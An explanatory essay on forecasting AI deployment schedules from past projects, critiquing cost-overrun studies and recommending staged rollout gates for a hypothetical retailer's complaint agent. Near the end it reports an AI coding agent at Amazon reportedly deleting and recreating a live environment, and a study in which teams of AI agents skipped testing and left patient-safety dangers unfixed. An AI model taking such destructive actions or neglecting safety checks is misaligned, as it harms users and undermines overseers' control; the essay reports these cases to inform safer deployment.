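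The simulation shows that links between components could produce a fat tail, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this on real projects. The simulated power law also begins at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. And the researchers had no evidence for one assumption the result depends on, that a fault costs as much to fix in every component it reaches as in the first. A better test would be to map the links in real systems before work starts, then check whether projects with a few highly connected components overrun the most.

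### The CHAOS report

The best-known figures on IT projects are much older. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research firm, surveyed 365 IT executives. Its *Chaos Report* (2014), a reprint of the results, classes 16.2% of projects as successes, meaning that they finished on time and on budget with every planned feature. Another 31.1% were cancelled, and 52.7% were "challenged", meaning that they finished late, over budget and with features missing. People most often quote the report's average cost overrun of 189%. The failure rates that Goedecke compares with those of AI projects come from a later edition.

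Jørgensen and Moløkken point out in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that Standish also describes these projects as costing 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of only 89%. The Standish report's numbers support the lower figure. According to its text, almost a third of projects had overruns of 150 to 200%, but its table lists only 10% with overruns between 101% and 200%, and 30% between 51% and 100%. The text and table agree only if the text means total cost as a percentage of the estimate.

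Even 89% is far above the 33% or 34% that three earlier surveys found. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspect the sample, because Standish later wrote that it had asked executives "to share failure stories". When they asked how Standish selected projects, it declined to explain, saying this would give away its business. They also doubt that the average could have fallen from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998. According to InfoQ, Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was also concerned about the 1996 results, held them back while he investigated, and attributed the shift to changes in software development.

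Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened. They also argue that the definitions encourage bad estimates. A team that expects to spend €1 million but asks for €2 million will probably succeed by Standish's standard, while a team that asks for €1 million and spends €1.05 million will not. At one organisation studied by Verhoef's group, the median project cost 38% less than forecast, although the average overrun was 286%. Standish would count most of those projects as within budget, even though the forecasts were poor.

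### Baselines and samples

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Suppose the retailer first guesses that its agent will cost $500,000, then approves a budget of $1 million, signs a contract for $1.2 million, and spends $1.5 million. The overrun is 200% against the first guess, 50% against the budget, and 25% against the contract. According to Locatelli, the average overrun on the Hong Kong roads likewise shrank from 11% when measured from the first approval stage to −1% when measured from the last.

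Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the final investment decision because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had good information. That seems right for a board, which has to decide using the figure it is given. But the owner may have changed the project since then. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* notes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one that was first costed. If the retailer decides halfway through that its agent should also speak Spanish, part of the overrun pays for something useful.

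Flyvbjerg's projects are not a random sample. His team uses only projects with reliable written records, and argues that organisations that keep and share such records are probably better managed than most, so overruns in general may be worse. That is plausible, but some of the records come from auditors, who may look more often at projects in trouble. The IT study also leaves out cancelled projects. The researchers say including them would make the results worse. It would make IT look riskier, but a project cancelled halfway may have spent less than its budget, so the effect on the average overrun is unclear.

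The averages have changed as the collection has grown. Between the 2019 and 2026 publications, the average overrun fell from 96% to 75% for hydroelectric dams and from 24% to 15% for roads. Averages also differ by country. Locatelli cites average rail overruns of 11% in the Netherlands and 48% in South Korea, though from only 26 and 16 projects. A planner with enough local records should prefer them to a world average.

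### Repeated parts and one-off designs

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the good record of solar power to modularity. A solar farm consists of one basic part, the cell, repeated many times in panels and arrays. A fault in one panel need not affect the others, and crews gain practice by installing the same panel many times. Repetition also makes the parts cheaper. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. Most nuclear plants, by contrast, are designed for one site, so their builders meet many problems for the first time.

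To test this, the researchers classed solar power, wind power, transmission and pipeline projects as modular. These 612 projects overran by 12% on average, compared with 54% for the other 10,399. The tail exponent was 2.63 for the modular group and 0.97 for the rest, which would mean that only the modular projects have a finite average overrun.

However, the four types the researchers called modular are the four with the lowest average overruns, and they acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure modularity. They classed pipelines, with an average overrun of 14%, as modular, but not roads, with 15%. IT makes up more than half of the non-modular group, and without it that group's average falls from 54% to 33%, which is still nearly three times the modular average. But if IT is the only type with an exponent of 1 or less, it probably accounts for much of the difference in the tails.

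Experience with a technology could matter as much as modularity. Air Quality News describes another study of energy projects, in which solar overruns shrank as the technology matured, while newer technologies such as hydrogen and carbon capture had particularly large overruns and delays. To separate the two explanations, engineers could rate how repetitive each project is without seeing its cost, and researchers could compare more and less repetitive projects that use equally mature technology.

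It is unclear whether shorter IT projects are safer. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project met its budget, but projects took 24% longer than expected on average. Each additional year of work added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. The 2022 study, however, found no significant difference in overruns between short and long projects, and the tails of the distribution were similar for small and large budgets. A small project can apparently overrun by as large a multiple as a big one, but its owner is much more likely to survive it. The $1,500 workflow job cost $425,000, about 280 times its budget, while a $10 million project that overran by the same multiple would cost $2.8 billion.

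## Forecasting an AI deployment from past projects

To check the chief operating officer's six-month promise against a reference class, the retailer's board needs the planned and actual durations of similar projects. The published surveys of AI projects don't include these, so the following example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

### One forecast from start to finish

The board first defines production as the agent resolving 70% of complaints without human help for four weeks in a row. The retailer then collects 20 past projects that added new software to an existing process. Each had completed a successful pilot and had a planned date for routine use.

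Companies cancelled 5 of the 20 projects. For each of the other 15, the board divides the actual duration by the planned duration to get the schedule ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means the project took 50% longer than planned. From lowest to highest, the ratios are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.5 and 5.0.

The forecast comes from counting along the list, as it did for Hong Kong's roads. Half of the 15 projects, rounded up, is eight, and the eighth ratio is 1.5, so the P50 is 6 × 1.5, or 9 months. 80% of the projects is 12, and the twelfth ratio is 2.3, so the P80 is 6 × 2.3, or 13.8 months.

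Those dates hold only if the retailer finishes its project, and five of the 20 companies didn't. Half of all 20 projects were finished within 1.8 times their planned duration, which is 10.8 months for the retailer's six-month plan. An 80% chance would require 16 finished projects, but only 15 finished, so no date gives the board 80% confidence. Four of the 20 met their planned date, so the retailer has a 20% chance of finishing in the promised six months.

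| Months after the pilot | Share done, finished projects only | Share done, all 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 20% |
| 9 | 53% | 40% |
| 10.8 | 67% | 50% |
| 13.8 | 80% | 60% |
| 18 | 87% | 65% |
| 30 | 100% | 75% |

Twenty projects is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from such rollouts, the true chance of meeting the planned date could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and the time by which half are finished could be anywhere from 7.8 to 30 months. These ranges are too wide for the board to choose between 10 months and 12. But even at the favourable end of each range, the rollout is more likely than not to take longer than six months.

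### Cancelled and unfinished projects

Both columns of the table are correct, but the board needs them for different decisions. To decide when to book trainers, assuming the agent works, it can use the figures for finished projects. To decide when to end its contract with a call centre, it needs to know the chance that the agent will be running by then. At 13.8 months that chance is 60%, compared with 80% among finished projects.

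The officer might argue that some cancellations shouldn't count. Suppose two of the five cancelled projects ended because another company bought the owner and switched to its own software. Without them, 15 of the 18 projects in the class finished. Half are now done by 10.2 months, which is barely different from before, but 80% are done by 30 months, whereas the full class never reaches 80%. The retailer could also change owners, which is a reason to count those two projects. The board should decide which cancellations count before anyone sees how the choice affects the forecast.

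Leaving out projects that are still running causes a different error, probably the more serious one for AI because most agent deployments are recent. Suppose all 20 projects had six-month plans and began together, and the retailer looked them up after a year. It would find 11 finished, 4 cancelled and 5 still running. The 11 finished projects give a P50 of 7.8 months and a P80 of 10.2, instead of 9 and 13.8, because the slower projects are still running.

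The simplest way to avoid undercounting late projects is to use only projects that began long enough ago for even the late ones to have finished, but that discards the newest evidence. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps that evidence. At each point in time, the analyst divides the number of projects that finish by the number still under way. A project that has run for ten months without finishing then counts as evidence that such projects can take more than ten months. The analyst shouldn't treat a cancelled project the same way, because that would assume it would have finished at the usual pace.

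### Which past projects to use

The retailer could draw its class from at least four places.

| Reference class | What it shares with the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own software rollouts | The same lawyers, billing system and estimators | Few projects, mostly with older technology |
| Other firms' AI projects | The technology | Few dated records, and firms publicise successes |
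| IT projects in general | Software that has to connect to other software | Very mixed, from payroll systems to websites |
| Megaprojects | Optimistic planners | Almost nothing about the work |

The retailer's own past rollouts can help forecast an AI deployment, though they are easy to overlook because they didn't involve AI. If its legal department took four months to approve a new returns system, it may well take as long to approve an agent that issues refunds. However, a retailer may have only six or eight such projects to forecast from.

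A wider class offers more cases but can obscure local patterns. In their Hong Kong study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared local roads with 863 road projects in 34 countries. The average delay was 58% in Hong Kong and 38% in the wider group. A planner whose road is scheduled to take eight years would expect it to take 12.6 years based on the local average, but 11 based on the international one. The study included so few Hong Kong roads that the gap between the averages could be due to chance, but local roads ran late significantly more often, eight times in ten compared with six in the wider group.

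The vendor may be the best source of data on other firms' AI projects. The retailer could ask for the planned and actual launch dates of the last 20 customers to sign, and which of them gave up. A list of happy customers would be of little use. If the vendor can't or won't supply this data, the board has reason to give less weight to its six-month estimate.

The largest record of past projects is for IT in general. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that public-sector IT projects took 24% longer than expected on average, which would turn a six-month estimate into about 7.4 months. The 15 finished projects in the invented class would average 11.3 months, so that example may be too pessimistic. But the IT average covers projects of every kind and doesn't measure the chance of cancellation.

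Megaprojects are the weakest choice of reference class for an AI deployment. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that Hong Kong's government rarely abandons a road project after accepting it in principle. A board can't use a class with almost no cancellations to estimate how likely it is to cancel an AI project.

A sensible retailer would start with its own rollouts, get the vendor's list, and make one forecast from each. If both forecasts put the date well past six months, the board can reject the promise without deciding which reference class is better.

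### Subscriptions, agents and whole departments

"AI project" is too broad a reference class, because companies that tell a survey they have deployed AI might have done very different things. One might have bought chatbot subscriptions for its staff, another added an agent to its refund process, and a third rebuilt its customer service department around agents.

Buying AI subscriptions mainly involves choosing a supplier, setting up accounts and persuading people to log in, so earlier software licence rollouts are a good comparison. An agent that issues refunds also needs access to the billing system, rules about which cases to pass to a person, and somebody who answers for its mistakes. The closest comparisons are projects that connected new software to a live process. Redesigning a department also changes jobs, targets and reporting lines, so past reorganisations and outsourcing projects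 may be a better guide to how long it will take than any software project.

Mixing these can badly distort a forecast. Suppose the five fastest projects in the example, with ratios from 0.8 to 1.2, turn out to have been subscriptions. Without them, the class has ten finished projects and five cancelled ones. None of them met its planned date, and half were done only by a ratio of 2.8, or 16.8 months instead of 10.8. (Fifteen projects are too few to conclude that nobody ever finishes on time.)

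The officer's phrase "run customer service" could mean either using an agent in one process or creating a new kind of department. The board's 70% target specifies how well the agent must perform, but not whether the retailer must also reorganise its staff by that date.

### What to record and how to update

Flyvbjerg and colleagues spent much of their effort on finding and checking old files. They limited the study to 25 roads because retrieving records took so much work, and three of those had no usable time estimate from the earliest stage. They then designed a standard form for future projects and trained officials to fill it in and use it to update the uplifts. A company could do the same for its AI projects with a one-page form that records:

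- the date of the decision, the planned production date, and what counts as production
- every later change to the plan, without overwriting the original
- the date of each milestone, such as access to billing data, legal approval and the first real customer
- the date of and reason for any pause or cancellation
- the time spent on coding, testing, integration, review and training
- which AI model the system used, and when that changed

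The original planned finish date matters most, because a company that overwrites its plan after each delay will end up with a record in which every project appears to have finished on time.

The forecast should change as time passes, even if nothing else happens. Suppose the five cancellations in the example came at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 times the planned duration. If the agent isn't live at the end of month six, the board should look only at the projects that were still going at that point, because those that had already finished or been cancelled no longer resemble this one.

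| Agent still not live after | Past projects still going | Share that eventually finished | Half were done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 20 | 75% | Month 10.8 |
| 6 months | 14 | 79% | Month 12 |
| 12 months | 5 | 80% | Month 21 |

A project still unfinished after six months has an even chance of finishing within another six months. After 12 months, it needs another nine for an even chance. The last row depends on only five projects, but the expected remaining time often grows like this when a few projects run very late, because a long delay suggests that the project is one of them. An officer who reports in month six that the agent needs "a few more weeks" should have a specific reason for expecting to finish so soon.

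Early progress should also raise the estimated chance of finishing on time only as much as past projects justify. Suppose the agent gets access to the billing system on schedule in month two. If 10 of the 20 past projects met their first milestone on time, including all 4 that finished on time, the chance of meeting the six-month date rises from 20% to 40%. The agent will still probably be late, as Kahneman's textbook was after a good start.

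### Two fast rewrites

A reference class consists of past projects, many of which may predate today's coding agents. Two software rewrites from 2026 suggest that these older projects could badly mislead a forecaster.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes running up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner has a conflict of interest, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, but the code is public and passed the existing tests on all six platforms.

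GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production Rust. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the rewrite took about three and a half months and cost around $120,000 in AI use, plus roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed "a year or two". If the rewrite took 14.5 weeks, it was about four to seven times faster than that estimate. GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues built some of the connecting software and reviewed the work.

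A forecaster who relied on earlier rewrites would have been far too pessimistic about both. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such rewrites used to go. A team estimates nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the team has to rewrite those too. The rewrite takes about 18 months if the team is lucky, and more than two years otherwise. The old program hardly changes during an 11-day rewrite, so AI may have removed a cause of delay as well as speeding up the coding.

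Yotzov and colleagues warn more generally that AI is developing in "a highly non-stationary setting", where the patterns in past data may not continue, and that even sophisticated extrapolations from the recent past "are prone to major errors". If AI is as unprecedented as some observers believe, they add, forecasters should be careful with historical analogies. Their solution is to ask thousands of executives about their own firms, because the relevant knowledge is spread among them. This makes sense for a national average, where individual errors can cancel out, but it doesn't help the retailer's board, which is trying to check the executive's own forecast.

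One answer to the warning is that a schedule ratio compares actual time with planned time, so it stays the same if AI halves both. The officer may have estimated six months because she expected AI to write most of the code. If so, the retailer shouldn't shorten the forecast again for faster coding, and the old ratios may still describe how far her plans tend to slip.

*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by the developer Piirainen, lists Sumner's public announcements about the first stable version of Bun written in Rust. On 24 June he said it would ship on 7 July, 13 days later. On 7 August one change remained, on 15 August the release slipped to Monday, and on that Monday it slipped to "tomorrow". It came out on 20 August, 57 days after the first announcement, for a schedule ratio of 4.4. Added work may explain part of the delay, since *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026)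 describes a release with many new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. One release can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a team with some of the fastest coding tools available can still misjudge a date two weeks away.

The same project also shows how much the apparent speed depends on what counts as finished.

| Point reached | Days from the start | Speed compared with one year |
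|---|---|---|
| All tests passed and the new code merged | 11 | 33 times faster |
| In use inside Anthropic's Claude Code | 45 | 8 times faster |
| Stable public release | 109 | 3 times faster |

When Sumner merged the code, he was "not yet confident enough to release it". His team then fixed 19 faults the port had introduced and went through 11 rounds of automated security review. The lower rows may understate the gain, because engineers working by hand would probably also have needed time for such checks after their year of coding. For the retailer, production means customers using the agent, so the second or third row is a fairer comparison than the first.

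### Splitting the project

AI doesn't speed up every part of a deployment equally, so the retailer can forecast the parts separately. Suppose a company has a 12-month plan in which coding takes 30% of the time, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding falls from 3.6 months to about 0.4, while the other 8.4 months stay as they were. The plan shrinks to about 8.8 months. In general:

new duration = T × (1 − f + f ÷ s)

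Here T is the original duration, f is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Even if coding were instant, the plan would take 8.4 months, so a better coding tool could save at most another 0.4 months.

The formula assumes that each stage starts after the previous one ends. If lawyers spend four months approving the use of customer data while engineers write code, faster coding may not make the launch any earlier.

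Forecasting each part of the project separately lets the retailer use both old and new evidence. Its records of how long legal approval and staff training took are probably still a fair guide, even if its records of coding time are useless. It should estimate coding time from recent projects that used similar AI tools.

A rewrite like Bun's is close to the best case for AI, so it doesn't prove that the retailer's agent will be ready in weeks. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification, so a coding agent can check whether the new one does the same thing, although it may miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun's tests made more than a million checks. The retailer has no such test for whether an apology to an angry customer was good enough. Its archive of past complaints would help, but only where staff handled them well.

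### When the rest speeds up too

The 8.8-month figure depends on the other 70% of the work staying as slow as before, and the two rewrites give some reason to doubt that it will. On the second day of the Bun port, the agents logged about 800,000 lines, none of which worked yet, according to Sumner. Getting the code to compile and pass its tests took most of the remaining time, and AI did most of that work too. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. At least two AI reviewers checked each piece of code before it was added. Sumner read much of the Bun code himself, but on GitHub's project no human read all 800,000 lines, according to a heading in Jovanović's account.

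Suppose the 12-month plan divides as follows, and AI also makes testing and integration four times faster and review twice as fast.

| Stage | Original plan (months) | Coding faster | Testing and integration faster too | Review faster too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Testing | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Integration | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Legal and quality review | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
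| Staff training and changeover | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 12.0 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

In the last column, the project takes about a third of its original time, so a forecast based on old projects would be far too long. Whether the retailer can finish that quickly depends on who has to do the remaining work. Agents can quickly connect two of the retailer's own systems, but they can't make a supplier grant access.

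Speeding up one stage of a project can also create queues. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that 1,277 changes proposed by Bun's automated account were awaiting a decision on 9 July, and 2,475 on 27 July. The count doesn't show why they were waiting, and some may have been duplicates, but agents were proposing changes faster than the project was dealing with them. GitHub avoided one large switchover by replacing its Copilot runtime a piece at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub did this in 128 separate sets of changes, with human review, while continuing to release new versions.

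A better model could also arrive halfway through the project. Suppose the retailer's agent resolves 60% of complaints in month four and the team expects to need five more months to reach 70%. A new model might reach the target the day it comes out. A company can even finish sooner by waiting for a new model. If eight months of work remain and a model due in three months would halve that work, a company that waits will finish in seven months. But release dates are forecasts too, and a new model may require the retailer to repeat its tests and legal approval.

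The retailer can check whether its reference class is out of date by comparing the schedule ratios of older and newer projects. A similar comparison led Flyvbjerg and colleagues to leave out Hong Kong's pre-1993 roads. Recently started AI projects that have already finished are bound to be quick ones, so a fair test would include unfinished projects too. It would compare all projects started in, say, the first half of 2025 with all those started in the first half of 2026, by the share in production by their planned date. If the share rose from 20% to 60%, the board should give the older projects little weight.

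## Setting a safe pace for deployment

A late AI agent does little harm by itself. If the retailer's agent takes eleven months instead of six, customers talk to human staff for another five months, at the company's expense. The danger comes when the company keeps the six-month date and gives up something else to meet it.

When a project runs late, teams often cut testing before anything else because it is the last step. Suppose the chief operating officer's plan allows four months to build the agent and two to test it on 3,000 complaints, but building takes five and a half. With two weeks left, the team tests the agent on 750 complaints and launches it.

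On a tight schedule, the agent also gets permission to issue refunds before the software to monitor them is ready. During the pilot, it could look up orders, but an employee issued any refunds. To settle complaints alone, it has to be able to pay out money itself. An engineer can grant that permission in an afternoon, but software that samples the refunds and alerts someone to odd patterns takes longer to build. If the retailer gets 10,000 complaints a month and the agent wrongly refunds 1% of them, it will have made about 300 mistakes by the time anyone reads the quarterly accounts.

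The officer has also given the call centre notice for month six, and its most experienced people may leave before then. They would recognise the agent's wrong answers and take over if the retailer switched it off. Once they have gone, postponing the launch leaves nobody to answer customers, so the retailer has a reason to launch an agent it knows isn't ready. Commonwealth Bank was able to withdraw its job cuts partly because the workers were still there.

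### Social Security and Amazon

In 2025 the US Social Security Administration introduced an AI bot on its phone line, and by July the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, former officials say the agency had tested such a bot under President Biden and judged it not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the chief information officer, said her team had wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first. Experienced staff were also leaving during the 2025 rollout. The agency lost about 7,500 employees, or 13%, in the year to January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank.

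This looks like a rushed launch that harmed the public, but no investigator has established that. The former officials have an interest in defending their decision to wait, and KFF Health News reports no test results showing whether the bot was ready.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General audited the phone service in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). According to the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the audit concluded that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its phone service improved during the 2025 fiscal year. But Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that callers who stayed on hold in June waited 64.5 minutes on average, while the agency's "average speed of answer" was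 13.3 minutes. The audit is evidence against the claim that the service collapsed, but it set out to check the phone statistics, not whether the bot's answers were right.

One of Amazon's two disputed incidents happened in December 2025, when its cloud business lost a tool that customers in one region use to track their spending. The Standard relays a *Financial Times* report that the interruption lasted 13 hours, after engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon calls the interruption brief and blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

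If Amazon is right, the retailer should still check permissions before it gives an agent access to a live system. Amazon made peer review mandatory for such access afterwards. Neither account gives evidence that a deadline played a part.

In March 2026, four serious outages hit Amazon's shopping site within a week, and one lasted six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone had deleted this from the later one. Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

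Roytburg also links the outages to Amazon's 30,000 recent job cuts, but this is her inference, and nobody has shown that a dismissed employee would have prevented the outages. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states as fact that poor review of AI-generated code caused the outages. Amazon denies this. Anyone who counts AI incidents from such entries will count some disputed claims as findings.

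### Four stages

In a staged deployment, a company gives the agent more freedom one step at a time. Stage gates separate the steps, and at each gate the project may expand only if it meets criteria the company set in advance.

At first, the retailer's agent drafts a reply and a refund for every complaint, while employees settle the complaint as usual without seeing the draft. Reviewers then compare the draft with what the employee did. Because customers never see the drafts, the retailer can safely include the disputed charges and damaged goods that its pilot left out, but it can't find out how customers would react to the agent's replies.

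Next, the agent proposes each refund and an employee approves it. An employee who has approved 200 good refunds in a row may stop reading them. The retailer can check for this by adding 20 refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many employees reject.

The agent then acts alone on a small share of complaints, say 5%. The retailer should pick these at random, because if employees pass on only the easy ones, the agent will look better than the people who handle the rest. The share can then grow to 20%, 50% and finally 100%, with a gate before each increase.

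| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | How to reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 3,000 drafts covering every type of complaint, with no serious error | Head of customer service | Switch the agent off |
| Act with approval | Employees change few drafts, and reviewers stop at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Heads of customer service and finance | Employees write their own replies again |
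| Act alone on 5% | No more wrong refunds or repeat calls than employees have, and alerts that reach someone within an hour | A risk officer outside the project | Send every complaint to employees and correct past refunds |
| Expand | The same limits hold after each increase | The risk officer, and the board before any job cuts | Go back to the previous share |

These thresholds are only examples, and the retailer would first have to define "serious error". It might count any refund of more than $500 to the wrong person, or any reply that reveals another customer's address. The chief operating officer shouldn't make the decision at any gate, because she would be judging her own forecast.

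Each step is harder to reverse than the one before. The retailer can discard a bad draft, but it may not recover a refund it has paid, and it could need months to replace a team it has dismissed. The retailer should therefore cut jobs only after the agent has handled all the complaints for a while.

### What a clean pilot can prove

Suppose the agent handles 300 complaints without a serious failure. If it fails on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

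(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For 300 clean cases the limit is 1%, which would mean 100 serious failures in 10,000 monthly complaints. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot can't rule out 1%.

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
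| 750 | 0.4% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

When the team cut its test from 3,000 complaints to 750, it could no longer rule out a rate of 10 to 40 failures a month, even if the test found none. If a test of 300 cases found one serious failure instead of none, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

The shortcut doesn't work for very small samples, but the full formula does. Ontario's government tested AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes, on two simulated conversations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 approved vendors' systems had some problem. Even a perfect score would have meant little, since two conversations without problems are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

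The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious failure. If they notice only half, the limit after 300 apparently clean cases is 2%. Another assumption is that the cases are independent. If the 300 complaints came from 30 late lorries, and the agent treats all the complaints about one lorry alike, the retailer has only about 30 independent cases and a limit near 10%.

Even a sound limit applies only to cases like those in the pilot, so a clean record on late deliveries can't be used to set a limit for disputed charges. Customers' behavior can also change after the launch, because some will discover which story gets a refund and tell others.

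A new model can change the agent's behaviour on every kind of complaint, so strictly the count of clean cases goes back to zero. Such changes can be frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The retailer can rebuild much of its evidence quickly if it keeps the complaints from the first stage and runs them through each new version.

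### From one agent to a team of agents

The retailer might pilot a single agent and later use several, with separate agents reading complaints, checking orders and paying refunds. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents can act less safely than one agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average spending to $1,000 per patient or less. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually running each model and set-up about 30 times.

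With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

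Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger to patients when they found one. Accounting for whether agents tested the program, found dangers and tried to fix them removed 84% of the average gap. However, another AI model judged these behaviours from the agents' transcripts, knowing how each run had turned out. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could still have influenced which quotations it looked for.

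Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though how much better varied across models. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Even with both, Opus 4.6 teams were 8 points below a single agent on the news task.

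The safety lead in these experiments was an AI agent, and all the models were Anthropic's. The result gives the retailer a good reason to test the whole team of agents again instead of relying on the pilot. It is weaker evidence about human organisations, although "everyone is responsible for safety" is a common instruction there too. A retailer could easily name one person with the authority to stop the rollout.

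### Planning for the slow end and the fast end

The forecast from past projects gave the retailer a 20% chance of finishing by month six and a 50% chance by month 10.8. The board needs to plan for both an early and a late finish, which call for different preparations.

Budget and staffing should cover the slow end of the forecast. If the call centre costs $150,000 a month and the agent goes live in month 14 instead of month six, the retailer needs another $1.2 million. It could hold that sum in reserve and negotiate a contract it can extend monthly. A quarter of the past projects in the example never finished, so the board also needs a plan in case it has to keep the call centre.

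Safeguards have to be ready in case the project finishes early. The quickest past project took 0.8 times its planned duration, which for the retailer would be 4.8 months. The off switch, the refund alerts and the rules for passing cases to a person should all work by then. The agent will probably take much longer, but businesses have recently adopted AI slightly faster than they forecast, and a new model could suddenly bring the agent up to its target.

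Review can become a bottleneck if the agent improves quickly. At two minutes per refund, approving 10,000 a month takes 333 hours, or about two full-time employees. A retailer that had planned for 2,000 would have staffed less than half of one full-time position, so customers would wait or reviewers would start approving refunds without reading them.

Some of this preparation may be unnecessary. The alert system could go unused for six months. But putting safeguards in place early is easier for the retailer than undoing several months of wrong refunds.

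### What slowness costs

Suppose the agent would save $3 per complaint, or $30,000 a month. Three extra months of testing would then cost $90,000 in lost savings. If a hidden fault would cost $600,000, the extra testing pays for itself when it has more than a 15% chance of catching one. The extra testing may not be worth doing for an agent that can do little damage.

Delay can also make customers worse off, so a board that counts the agent's mistakes but not the employees' will wait too long. If a company receives 10,000 complaints a month, and employees mishandle 2% of them while the agent would mishandle 1%, each month of waiting means another 100 mishandled complaints.

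Employees may not wait for an official AI tool. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that between April and August 2025, 94% of government staff's use of generative AI was on websites the government hadn't approved. Staff visited 400 AI sites, and Microsoft's security software rated about 60% of them unsafe. Slow approval can't be the whole explanation, because staff already had an approved tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat. The ministry in charge hadn't analysed why they mostly used others.

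Gates can also become formalities. The same audit found that Ontario approved all 20 AI scribe vendors even though evaluators had noticed inaccuracies in the notes from most of their scribes. Eleven of the approved vendors had submitted no outside audit report or security certification, and five had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the process required.

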